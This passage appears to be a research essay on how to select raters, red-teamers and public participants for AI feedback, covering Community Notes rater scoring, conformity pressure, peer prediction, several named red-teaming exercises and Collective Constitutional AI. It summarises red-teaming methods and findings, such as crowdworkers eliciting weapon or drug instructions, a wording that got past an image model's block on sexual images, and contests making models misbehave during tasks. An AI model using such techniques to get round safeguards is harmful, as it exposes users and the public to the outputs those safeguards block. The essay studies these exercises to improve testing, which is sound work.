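A rating is valid only if the rater couldn't yet have known the outcome. It must come before the note's first verdict and within 48 hours of the note's creation, after which X publishes the ratings. The note must also have ended up as Helpful or Not Helpful. A match is a valid rating that agrees with the final verdict. An abuse error is a helpful rating on a note that other raters overwhelmingly tagged as harassment or abuse. Someone with 24 matches in 30 valid ratings scores 0.80, but a single abuse error lowers this to 0.47.

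The software first fits its model to everyone's ratings and gives each note a provisional verdict. It then scores the raters, drops those below 0.66 and those whose own notes did badly, and fits the model again without them. In *Birdwatch* (the programme's original name), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report that these filters removed roughly half of the raters and ratings in the early data.

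### The case for track records

An entry test covers a few minutes of work, while a track record can reveal someone who stopped reading in the second week. Suppose a careful rater matches 85 percent of verdicts and a careless one, who picks at random, matches 50 percent. With 30 valid ratings and a cutoff of 0.66, the careful rater has a 99.7 percent chance of staying and the careless one has a 5 percent chance. The score needs that many ratings to work. Community Notes requires ten ratings in total, but only one has to be valid, and a random rater with one valid rating has a 50 percent chance of staying.

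A track record can also expose hostile raters when there are few of them. Truong and colleagues simulated raters who marked down every note they considered helpful. The filter removed most of them when they were a small minority, and the few it missed did little damage. When they made up about 12 percent of the pool, they defeated the filter by shifting the verdicts, as the coordinated attackers described earlier did, and the system published no helpful notes.

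Evidence from real ratings suggests a smaller benefit. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) replayed 202,315 ratings of 1,670 notes through a system that combines reputation weights with other safeguards. The paper reports that the system matched Community Notes' verdicts 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.1 percent for a simple majority vote. The system did 1.5 percentage points better than majority voting on notes with 5 to 15 ratings, where one bad rater matters more. But Community Notes' verdicts already depend on a reputation filter, so the replay can't show which method was right more often.

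### When the raters set their own standard

Scoring raters by agreement is circular when the standard is their own combined verdict. Suppose a pool splits into two groups, of 55 and 45 percent, that give opposite answers on half the items and the same answers on the rest. The smaller group matches the majority verdict on only half the items, so a cutoff of two thirds removes it. Two randomly chosen raters agreed on about 75 percent of items before the removal and agree on all of them afterwards. A developer who tracks agreement would see a large improvement, although nobody's judgment got better. If an earlier eligibility rule had reversed the groups' sizes, the same cutoff would have removed the other group.

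A rater can also protect her score by choosing what to rate. Suppose she matches the majority on 90 percent of ordinary items and 30 percent of contested ones. If half her ratings are on contested items, she matches 60 percent overall and has a 29 percent chance of meeting the cutoff after 30 ratings. If she cuts contested items to a fifth of her ratings, she matches 78 percent and has a 95 percent chance. Her opinions haven't changed, but the pool has lost most of her ratings on contested items, where they would have added something.

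Community Notes reduces the problem because a note is rated Helpful only if raters from both sides approve it. Notes that divide raters usually get no verdict, so ratings of them don't count towards anyone's score. An online forum post, *Community Notes by X*, still objects that raters must do "two contradictory things", because they should give their honest opinion but earn the right to write notes by predicting the group's verdict.

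### Rating Impact and the drift towards the majority

A contributor's right to write notes depends on a score called Rating Impact, which Twitter, now X, introduced in September 2022. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual verdict and falls when it doesn't. Twitter announced that new contributors would start at zero and could write notes once they reached five. Writers can lose the right if at least three of their five latest notes are rated Not Helpful.

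Alimohammadi and colleagues used the public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 to reconstruct each rater's and note's weekly position on the programme's viewpoint line, and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the less populated side of the line fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Those who remained there were also closer to the centre, at an average distance of 0.41, down from 0.52.

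They also followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after that date. For each rating, they multiplied the rater's position by the note's, which gives a high number when both are far out on the same side. The rank correlation between this viewpoint match and the rating (1 would be perfect) fell from 0.792 before the date to 0.525 after it, so people's viewpoints had become a weaker predictor of their ratings.

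The share of posts receiving a first note that were on controversial topics also fell, by 3.4 percentage points. The share of those first notes that ended up Helpful rose from 6.1 to 12.6 percent on controversial topics, but from 6.2 to 19.9 percent on others. Minority-side raters cut the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, with no clear fall in how much they rated overall. We would expect this if they were protecting their scores, as in the example above.

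The topic labels are rough. Alimohammadi and colleagues counted arguments about the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and climate change as uncontroversial, and their word-based classifier left 64 percent of notes without a topic. Two AI classifiers gave the same topic as the word-based one only about 11 percent of the time. The gap between controversial and other notes still widened with all three classifiers. It also widened when the researchers ignored topics and defined controversy by how much a note divided raters.

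### A rater who expects to be judged

Alimohammadi and colleagues explain these changes with a model of a rater who wants to be honest but also expects a penalty for disagreeing. The rater chooses the report that minimises:

`ρ/2 × (report - own view)^2 + (1 - ρ)/2 × (report - expected verdict)^2`

The weight on honesty, ρ, lies between 0 and 1. The best report is a weighted average:

`report = ρ × own view + (1 - ρ) × expected verdict`

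Suppose a rater would privately give a note 0.2 and expects a verdict of 0.8. If ρ is 0.9, she reports 0.26. If ρ is 0.5, she reports 0.5, and half of her disagreement with the expected verdict is missing from the data. The model assumes that ρ is lower for more controversial notes, where disagreeing seems riskier.

When everyone is honest, the software's estimates of helpfulness approach the true values as ratings accumulate. When raters conform, some estimates stay wrong however many ratings arrive, because each rating mixes the rater's own view with the expected verdict and the software treats the mixture as an honest opinion. The minority also looks smaller than it is. In the model, a rater's estimated position is, on average:

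`w × true position + (1 - w) × average position of all raters`

Here w is an average of ρ across notes, with more weight on divisive ones. A rater whose true position is -0.04 appears at about +0.01 if the majority is on the positive side, the average position is 0.2, and w is 0.8. The software would then count her as part of the majority.

The model assumes that raters conform, so these results can't be evidence that they did. It also assumes that raters choose notes at random, while the data suggest that minority-side raters avoided controversial ones. Avoidance may matter as much as insincere ratings, and a model of it would need to let raters skip notes.

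### Did Rating Impact cause the change?

Several other things changed in the same few months of 2022:

| Date | Change | How it could affect the results |
|---|---|---|
| September | New contributors must earn a Rating Impact of five to write | The rule under study |
| September onwards | Twitter admits larger groups of contributors | Newcomers alter everyone's estimated position |
| Around 1 October | Twitter relaxes its definition of a helpful note | More notes qualify, perhaps unevenly across topics |
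| October | All US users can see published notes | Contributors write and rate for a much larger audience |
| Late October | Elon Musk takes over Twitter | Different people may join, leave or post |
| 11 December | People outside the US can rate notes | Raters bring other political divisions |
| 21 December | The Rating Impact requirement extends to existing contributors | Most early members face the rule for the first time |

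The last date is a problem for the causal claim. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) quotes Community Notes as saying that the September requirement had covered only new contributors but would now apply retroactively to everyone. The 1,202 people whose correlation fell were all existing contributors, and the researchers measured them until 1 January 2023. For the first 81 of the 92 days after the cutoff, these people didn't need the score to write notes.

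They did have some reason to care about it. According to MediaPost's *Birdwatch, Twitter's Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Feature, Now Available To All U.S. Users*, any contributor who wrote too many unhelpful notes could lose the right to write and needed five more points of Rating Impact to regain it. They may also have guessed that the rule would apply to them. But according to Wojcik and colleagues, the programme was already discarding the ratings of people who disagreed with its verdicts too often, so the comparison is between weaker and stronger pressure to agree.

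The takeover can't easily explain the result of one test, in which the distribution of raters' positions abruptly became less two-sided at 1 October, almost four weeks before Musk took control. But that test used only nine weekly estimates on each side of the date, and neighbouring estimates share most of their data because each uses all the ratings to date. The correlation among the 1,202 raters declined steadily rather than all at once, which would fit any of the gradual changes in the table. Comparing minority-side raters with others removes influences that affected both groups equally, but a change of owner may have pleased one political side and driven away the other.

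The fall in the correlation also has more than one possible explanation. Raters may have hidden their views, or they may have started judging notes on their merits instead of by side, as Twitter wanted. The software may also have become worse at estimating raters' positions. Its error in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76 percent after the cutoff, and poor estimates would weaken the correlation even if nobody behaved differently. Twitter said the September rule had greatly improved average note quality, but the announcement that BGR quotes contains no figures.

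### What early and new users can settle

Alimohammadi and colleagues checked whether newcomers had caused the drift by comparing people who were active before 1 October with people who joined over the next three months. Between October and January, early users moved an average of 0.049 towards the majority side, while new users moved an average of 0.003 away from it. The share of early users on the minority side fell from 31.4 to 24.8 percent, while the share of new users there hardly changed, going from 50.3 to 49.5 percent.

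This rules out the simplest alternative, in which nobody's position moves and newcomers merely outnumber the minority, but the newcomers could still have had an indirect effect. Positions on the line are relative, and the software re-estimates them as ratings arrive, so adding many people with different habits can move an early user who rates exactly as before. When the researchers used a 2025 version of the software, the minority's share of early users fell by 3.0 points instead of 6.6.

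Neither group shows what would have happened without the rule. New users faced it from their first day, so they may have conformed from the start and had no room to change. Their line would also be flat if the rule had no effect on them and something else changed the early users' behavior. If anything, the threshold gave new users a stronger reason to conform than early users had before 21 December.

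The December extension offers a better test. Early members who already had five points could keep writing, while those just short of five needed more. If the rule causes conformity, the second group's ratings should have moved towards the expected verdicts after 21 December, and the first group's should not have. Both groups experienced the same takeover and influx of newcomers. A platform could get an even clearer answer by applying the requirement to a random half of its new members.

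### People who leave on their own

Contributors also leave on their own. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), with data since updated to June 2026, found that about 40,000 people a month write notes and about 605,000 write or rate them. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40 percent were still writing a year later, compared with 31 percent of those who started in the second half of 2024.

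The programme has replaced many of the people it lost, but its output depends on a small group. Since 2024, the top 1 percent of authors have written 36 percent of all helpful notes. X gives its most successful writers further privileges, such as seeing when users request a note. Stewart and colleagues report that these "Top Writers" need a Writing Impact score of at least ten and a helpful rating on at least 4 percent of their notes. The privileges give experienced writers better opportunities to add to their scores.

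X publishes few notes, so Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether disappointment leads people to leave. They compared first-time authors whose notes scored just above the publication threshold with those whose notes scored just below it, and found no clear evidence that publication made people more likely to write again. The retention figures begin after Rating Impact took effect for everyone, so they can't show whether the rule drives people away.

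### Scoring raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend directly on matching the verdict. Their method has two stages. The first fits the usual Community Notes model. The difference between the actual and predicted rating is called the residual. The second stage calculates the variance of each rater's residuals, a measure of how widely they scatter, and fits the model again with this weight:

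`rater's weight = 1 / variance of the rater's residuals`

If one rater's residuals are typically 0.2 and another's 0.4, their variances are 0.04 and 0.16, so the first rater counts four times as much. A rater who regularly disagrees with the majority keeps her influence if her viewpoint explains the disagreement.

On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7 percent and the median error by 28 percent, so it predicted typical ratings much better but still made many of the large errors. Alimohammadi and colleagues also prove that, if raters are honest, these weights give the most precise estimates of helpfulness among methods of this type. Neither result shows that the published notes would be more accurate.

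A predictable rater may also contribute nothing. Suppose notes' helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.2, and someone marks every note helpful without reading it. The model attributes most of this to generosity, which leaves a variance of about 0.04. An honest rater might mark 70 percent of notes helpful, as the model predicts. Each of her ratings is 0 or 1 while the prediction is 0.7, so her variance is about 0.21. The person who reads nothing would get about five times her weight. Someone who always votes with their own side would also fit the model well.

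The method is also still partly circular, because the model learns from the whole pool of raters which disagreements count as a viewpoint. The earlier research on a second axis found that a single axis misses some real divisions. If that axis mostly captures left and right, a rater who disagrees with others about trust in institutions may look erratic, and their ratings would then count for less.

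### Credit from opponents

YourView, a nonprofit website for discussing policy before Australia's 2013 election, gave participants a credibility score. People voted on proposals and on one another's comments, according to Ovadya and Thorburn. The site reported both the plain percentage in favour of each proposal and a "Public Wisdom" percentage, which gave the most weight to people with the highest credibility scores.

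Such a score can avoid rewarding conformity if people earn it from their opponents. A supporter of a proposal would gain credibility when opponents approve of her comments, while approval from her own side would add little or nothing. Suppose 600 people support a proposal and 400 oppose it, but the opponents have earned twice as much credibility on average. If votes are weighted by credibility, support falls from 60 percent to 600 / (600 + 800), or 43 percent, which reverses the result.

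Whether track records should decide who stays depends on what the ratings are for. A rater's credibility with opponents may be a useful guide to whether they understand a dispute, but relying on it gives extra votes to people who write well, which conflicts with using a representative sample as an authority. Opponents also need something to judge, so a rater who only clicks on answer A or B would have to add a short reason.

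### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding informative reports when nobody has the right answer. A basic version uses one rater's report to forecast what another, randomly chosen rater will say, and pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. The general lesson Alimohammadi and colleagues draw from this research is that people should be judged against a target they don't determine themselves.

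Suppose 20 percent of raters find a reply harmful. A rater who finds it harmful expects 40 percent of the others to agree with her, while a rater who finds it harmless expects 15 percent of the others to call it harmful. If the developer pays raters for matching another rater, the first rater earns more by lying, because she expects to match 60 percent of the time by saying "harmless" and 40 percent by saying "harmful".

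Under peer prediction, the developer converts "harmful" into a forecast of a 40 percent chance that another rater will call the reply harmful, and "harmless" into a forecast of 15 percent. The rater loses money in proportion to the forecast's squared error. A rater who finds the reply harmful has an expected error of 0.24 if she is honest and 0.30 if she lies. For a rater who finds it harmless, the figures are 0.13 and 0.19. Both do best by telling the truth, even though the rater who finds the reply harmful expects to be in the minority.

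This works only if the other raters are honest too. If everyone always says "harmless", the error falls to 0.02, compared with an average of 0.15 when everyone is honest, so raters earn more if they all do this. Later versions compare pairs of raters on several items and subtract how often their answers match across different items from how often they match on the same item. In this example, honest raters' answers match 76 percent of the time on the same item and 68 percent of the time across different items, which leaves 8 points. Raters who always say "harmless" match 100 percent of the time in both cases, so they get zero.

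The method can still reward raters who share a shortcut. If two raters always choose the longer of two answers, and A is longer as often as B, their choices match 100 percent of the time on the same item and 50 percent of the time across different items, so they earn 50 points without reading either answer. The basic version also requires knowing what people with each opinion expect of others, and those expectations may differ between groups.

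### From notes to AI feedback

Paid raters may feel more pressure to conform than volunteers, since with a low score they can lose income as well as the right to write notes. The earlier accounts of crowdworkers guessing at the requester's opinion are more direct evidence of this than anything from X, though they don't show how much this guessing changes the ratings. Developers can reduce the pressure by hiding other people's ratings and the final verdicts, so that raters have less to base their guesses on. Assigning items at random also prevents raters from avoiding controversial ones.

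Preference data usually has far fewer ratings per item than a published note. The replay in *Deliberative Curation* suggests that reputation helps most when ratings are scarce, but the majority verdict of three raters is a poor standard for judging one of them, because that rater's own vote decides the result whenever the other two disagree. Suppose two careful raters are each right 80 percent of the time and a third picks at random. The third rater matches the majority on 66 percent of items, enough to meet Community Notes' cutoff. If the developer compares him only with the other two, on items where they agree, he matches 50 percent of the time.

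Leaving out a rater's own vote makes carelessness easier to detect, but it doesn't protect an honest minority. For that, the developer needs a standard independent of the pool's opinions. It can include questions that have a defensible answer, as in a fair entry test, and remove raters based only on their answers to those. To measure how much a score encourages conformity on questions of value, it could give all raters the same items and tell a random half that agreement will decide who stays.

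## Choosing people to red-team a model

Scores based on agreement are a poor way to choose red-teamers. A lone objection is usually outvoted in rating, but a fault that only one red-teamer thought of may be the most useful finding. Developers judge a red team by the range and seriousness of the faults it finds, so including one unusual participant can matter more than making the group representative.

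If participants work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a particular fault is:

`P(found) = 1 - (1 - p1) × (1 - p2) × ... × (1 - pn)`

Here p1 is the first participant's chance of finding it, p2 is the second's, and so on. Suppose a model gives bad advice on storing laboratory chemicals, and 100 ordinary participants each have a 0.1 percent chance of finding this. Together they have a 9.5 percent chance. Adding another 100 people like them would raise it to 18 percent, while adding one chemist with a 50 percent chance instead would raise it to 55 percent.

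The developer doesn't always know whom to invite, though. If only 2 percent of people would notice a fault, perhaps because they speak a particular dialect, a random group of 50 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of 200 has a 98 percent chance. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) treats expert and public red-teaming as complementary for this reason. Experts simulate sophisticated attacks, while members of the public run into everyday failures and unintended uses that experts may not anticipate.

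### Who probes and who judges

Getting a model to produce a harmful output and recognising it as harmful can take different knowledge, so an exercise needs an eligibility rule for each job. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at Anthropic in which crowdworkers did both jobs. They talked to an AI assistant, picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and scored their own success from 0 to 4 at the end. The researchers did not define "harmful". Some workers asked the assistant for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a workable answer from nonsense.

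Three reviewers then judged 1,000 of the attacks. Agreement (kappa) among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32 on the five-point scale, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scores to success or failure. The number of faults an exercise reports therefore depends partly on who judges the attacks.

In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, piloted a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Red-teamers reported how many of their attacks had worked, and separate annotators judged the conversations. NIST (2025) lists 741 answers to the question of whether a system had broken its rules, of which 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 (15 percent) were "unable to determine". These answers also cover scripted tests and ordinary use, so they don't show how hard the red-teaming conversations were to judge.

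### A crowd dominated by about 50 people

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people in the US, 307 through Amazon Mechanical Turk and the rest through the freelancing site Upwork. About 50 of them made roughly 80 percent of the 38,961 attacks. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful replies from the model.

The researchers asked about demographics in an anonymous survey, which 115 people answered. Only one identified as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't link the answers to the attacks, so they couldn't test whether different people found different faults. The survey also may not describe the people who did most of the work. If the busiest workers were as likely to answer as everyone else, only about 18 of the top 50 would have filled it in.

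Payment also affected the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one sentence with a few words changed. They produced many attacks this way but probably found few new faults in the model.

The crowd found a wide range of problems, from hate speech to subtle misinformation and advice on unethical but non-violent behaviour. But nobody tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models had been trained on code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowd's data. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that recruiting more domain experts or mentioning code in the instructions might have filled the gap on code, but their exercise can't show which would have worked better.

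### Attackers and judges from the targeted group

In Google's *STAR* project, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps to match participants to the group an attack targets. They recruited 313 US residents, of whom 225 attacked a model and 286 judged the results. For attacks meant to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group, such as Black women, the researchers assigned half to members of that group and half to other people.

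| Measure | Members of the group | Other people | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | No |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | No |
| Hate speech conversations judged to break the rule | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Stereotype conversations judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% | No |
| Both kinds of conversation together | 45% | 39% | Yes |

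Matching attackers made no clear difference to how often they succeeded. But success rates don't show whether members of a group found faults that other people would have missed, because two sets of attackers could both succeed 30 percent of the time and expose different problems.

Matching judges had a clearer effect, consistent with the group differences in safety ratings described earlier. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to flattering stereotypes. Non-members more often objected when the model let a user's offensive remark pass, and were more likely to accept a reply because it contained a disclaimer. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two sets of judges mostly read different conversations, with only 17 percent judged by both. The paper also reports the combined rate for non-members inconsistently, as 30 percent in the text and 39 percent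 in its table.

Two judges read each conversation and explained their decisions. If their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third person, also matched to the group, read both explanations and gave another rating. As a result, judging took about as long as attacking, at 1,622 hours compared with 1,614. Matching also depended on recruiting enough people from each group. The researchers couldn't find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted, so they covered attacks on those groups less evenly.

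### Open entry in the United States

Any US resident aged 18 or over could join the online red-teaming round of the ARIA pilot, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers wanted a broad mix, including lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers. Participants tried to make a television guide reveal plot endings, a meal planner give harmful food advice and a travel guide invent facts.

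The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, so eligibility was open in the first round but selective in the second. They had asked people in the online round to cause as many failures as possible. Choosing finalists by the number of failures they cause can reduce the range of faults a team finds. Suppose two people each find the same 20 faults, while a third finds only five, all of them new. The two highest scorers would find 20 faults together, but either of them paired with the third person would find 25.

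Around 40 researchers took part at the conference and found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Kennedy and colleagues consider the public model effective. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran both events. Their paper doesn't give the number of faults found in either round, so it can't show what selecting the top scorers gained or lost.

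Prize contests attract far more attempts. In a month-long contest in 2025, run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave while carrying out tasks. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes, or 3.4 percent, and paid $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success. Many successes may be variations on the same fault, so each distinct fault probably cost much more to find. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, values such contests because determined people can find new attacks on models that already resist known ones.

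### Specialists from nine Asian countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) chose people for their knowledge of a culture. In November 2024, 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, tested four models for stereotypes in English and their own languages. They first held workshops to decide which kinds of bias mattered most in each country, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. They added caste to the list for India and physical appearance for South Korea. The organisers also consulted on what should count as harmful in each country and trained the annotators to apply the resulting guide.

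The specialists got 1,335 biased replies in half a day, 69.4 percent of them in languages other than English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker in those languages, but acknowledges that the participants' language skills affected the figure. To compare the languages, we would need to know how many attempts people made in each. If they wrote about 70 percent of their prompts in languages other than English, equally strong safeguards would give the same result.

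A single message was enough to produce 86.1 percent of the biased replies, but the challenge's scoring system encouraged participants to use single messages. The organisers also told them to behave like ordinary users, so the results are better evidence of everyday bias than of what a determined attacker could do.

Selecting people for their expertise in a culture didn't necessarily bring in people from outside the AI field. The University of Tokyo (2024) reports that Japan's six participants came from two universities, a research centre for language models, the government's AI safety institute and a deep learning association. A month later, more than 300 people from seven of the countries joined an online round with the same kind of task, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. IMDA's summary has no separate results for the online group, so it can't be used to compare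 specialists with the public.

### Invited experts at OpenAI

OpenAI starts with the risks it wants to investigate and then looks for people who know about them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff first set priorities using early test results and their expectations of what a model will be able to do. These priorities included natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, while misinformation and bias were more important for the image generator DALL-E 3. Outside testers can then add to these priorities.

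Invited testers sometimes use a model before OpenAI has added its safety measures. This can reveal what the model can do, although some findings may no longer apply to the finished product. Testing after release shows how the whole system behaves, but by then users have already been exposed to its faults.

Outside testers found that the voice version of GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. They also found a type of wording that got past DALL-E's block on sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Scientists assessed whether the o1 models could help design biology experiments. That task needed scientific training, but almost anyone might have noticed a chatbot speaking in their own voice, so access before release probably mattered more than expertise for finding that fault.

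Ahmad and colleagues describe their own company's programme, and their examples are successes. They don't count the faults each kind of expert found or compare those faults with what the public would have found. The company's staff also make the first decisions about what to test, so a risk they haven't considered may have no expert assigned to it.

### What participants were told to look for

These exercises differed in their instructions as well as their participants. Weidinger and colleagues sorted four sets of conversations by subject: those from STAR, those from Anthropic's 2022 crowd, those from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and those in which ordinary users had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. The table shows what share of each set fell under six of the 20 subjects.

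| Subject | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON contest | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Racism | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Software and image analysis | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |

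The last two subjects made up almost 44 percent of users' complaints but hardly appeared in any of the exercises. A poor restaurant recommendation is usually less serious than help with a crime, so this gap doesn't mean the exercises failed. The models and interfaces also differed, and STAR's participants couldn't upload files. But the three exercises had quite different entry rules and still left much the same gap, probably because they all sent people looking for dramatic failures.

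STAR's focus on bias clearly came from its instructions, which assigned participants a rule to break and often a group to target. Anthropic's crowdworkers had a much more open request to "make the AI behave badly", so we can't infer from the table that they cared less about racism than STAR's participants did.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of instructions alone in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They adapted the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's and Gray Swan's, to ask for physical harm, psychological harm or harm to a person's autonomy, each at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One AI model followed every version to attack five models, including itself, and another AI judged the 20,812 usable results.

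A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change in the model under attack multiplied them by about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17 percent, roughly the average in these tests, the first change would raise it to 20 percent and the second to 21 percent. The kind of harm the attacker was told to look for therefore mattered almost as much as the model it was attacking.

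Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. The rate was 15.1 percent when the instructions included definitions of harm and 18.7 percent when they didn't. These two results are less certain, because the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways.

The experiment shows that two exercises with different instructions can get different results from identical attackers. No people took part, so it can't show how much the choice of people matters or whether people would respond to instructions as the AI did. The attacker comparison in STAR is better evidence on the choice of people, because members of a group and other people had the same kind of instructions.

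To separate the two effects, a developer could give different groups the same instructions. Suppose nurses asked to look for medical faults find 30 of them, while crowdworkers asked to look for any fault find 10 medical ones. If a second group of crowdworkers gets the nurses' instructions and finds 22, the instructions account for 12 of the 20 extra faults and the choice of people for the other eight. The split could differ if the nurses switched instructions instead, so the developer should test all four combinations of people and instructions.

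### Vetting and open entry

The security case for vetting is strongest when testers use a model without its safety measures, because a malicious tester could get help that the released product would refuse. The findings are also sensitive, because anyone who learns of a fault can exploit it until the developer fixes it. Ganguli and colleagues warned that their collection of attacks could help someone train a more harmful model, but published it because they judged that the benefit to research outweighed the risk. Feffer and colleagues decided not to publish their attacks, but offer them to researchers and to the safety teams of the affected companies. Ahmad and colleagues add that legal issues or trade secrets can make outside testing impractical.

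A large team has a statistical advantage in red-teaming, but it is also more likely to leak. Suppose each participant has a 0.2 percent chance of revealing a serious fault before the developer fixes it. The chance of at least one leak is 4 percent with 20 participants and 60 percent with 457. Vetting can reduce both the number of people who know about the fault and each person's chance of leaking it.

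The case for open entry starts with the weaknesses of a company's own staff. Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams may know too much about the system, rely on the developer's categories of harm and lack diversity. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, cite research finding that most employees who do this work have little training in languages, culture, history, law or ethics. They recommend combining technical staff with policy experts, ethicists and people who know the field where the system will be used. A company could hire such people and still keep its findings secret, but open entry can also reach people the company wouldn't have thought to hire.

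Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has fixed the problems its red team found. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) discusses both public oversight of the findings and public participation in the testing. Findings are sometimes withheld for reasons other than security. The Decoder reports that the results of the CAMLIS exercise remained unpublished for political reasons.

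Open entry needs less strict checks than a public vote. Someone with 100 false accounts can cast 100 votes, but can't invent a fault that the developer can reproduce. Identity checks are still useful when there are prizes, or when the organisers publish how many participants found each fault.

A developer can use both approaches, with a small vetted team for unreleased models and dangerous subjects, and open entry for products that anyone can already use. The public can also help test safeguards against serious leaks. In the ARIA pilot, NIST used plot endings as a stand-in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, so participants could try to extract a secret without learning anything harmful. But a model may protect plot endings much better or worse than it protects instructions for making a weapon. A vetted team could check this by testing whether the models that reveal plot endings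 also reveal the dangerous material.

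## Asking the public to set rules for a model

A red-teamer can report that a chatbot wrote erotica for an adult, but the developer's rules determine whether that is a fault. Company staff usually write those rules, but since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each consulted outsiders about them or related questions.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they could say | Who made the final choice |
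|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | They proposed general principles and voted on them | Researchers, using a consensus score |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | They discussed chatbots in small groups and answered a survey | Meta |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | They ranked answers and explained why | OpenAI's internal review |
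| Anthropic Public Record, 2025 | 51,993 Americans | They answered questions about AI in general | No rule was at stake |
| Anthropic's talks, 2026 | Invited scholars, clergy and philosophers | They discussed character and ethics in private | Anthropic |

Coyne's authority model requires a representative group and a developer that has agreed to follow the result. Participants also need to understand what they are choosing, or the result may not reflect what they want. An exercise can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, and the largest exercise in the table gave its participants the least power.

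### Who took part in Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic ran the first project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into AI. They asked Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on those rules. A survey company supplied a sample balanced by age, gender, income and geography. Huang and colleagues couldn't balance it by race because they depended on the company's demographic data.

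The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. According to the paper's main text, applicants had to have read news about it or discussed it with family and friends. According to the appendix, they had to have both read an article about it in the last four months and had a conversation about it in the last month. Pilots without the screen drew more spam, and efforts to educate participants hadn't solved the problem.

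Huang and colleagues defend the screen by citing a Pew survey from March 2023, in which 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, and they assumed from this that the screen would not bias the sample much. This defence is weak. Many people who have heard of a product have never discussed it or read an article about it, so the share who passed was probably well below 58 percent. The size of that share also doesn't show how biased the sample was, because the bias depends on whether the people who failed would have voted differently.

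Suppose 86 percent of people who pass the screen agree with a rule, in both of the opinion groups that the software finds, but only 60 percent of those who fail would agree. Among those who pass, the rule scores 0.74, which clears the project's cutoff of 0.723. If 58 percent of adults pass, agreement among all adults is 75 percent and the score is 0.56. If 25 percent pass, agreement is 67 percent and the score is 0.44. In both cases, the rule gets into the constitution only because of the screen.

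Some evidence suggests that people's opinions about AI vary with their familiarity with it. In Anthropic's later survey (2026), 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who didn't use AI at all. Using AI is different from having talked about it, and worrying about jobs is different from choosing rules for a chatbot, but the gap makes it hard to assume that the screen didn't bias the results.

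The screen is easier to defend as a way of getting informed answers, since someone who doesn't know what a chatbot is can't say much about how one should behave. It produced a group that understood AI somewhat better but was less representative of the public. Huang and colleagues recommend more education for communities with little exposure to AI, which would reduce the need for such a screen.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

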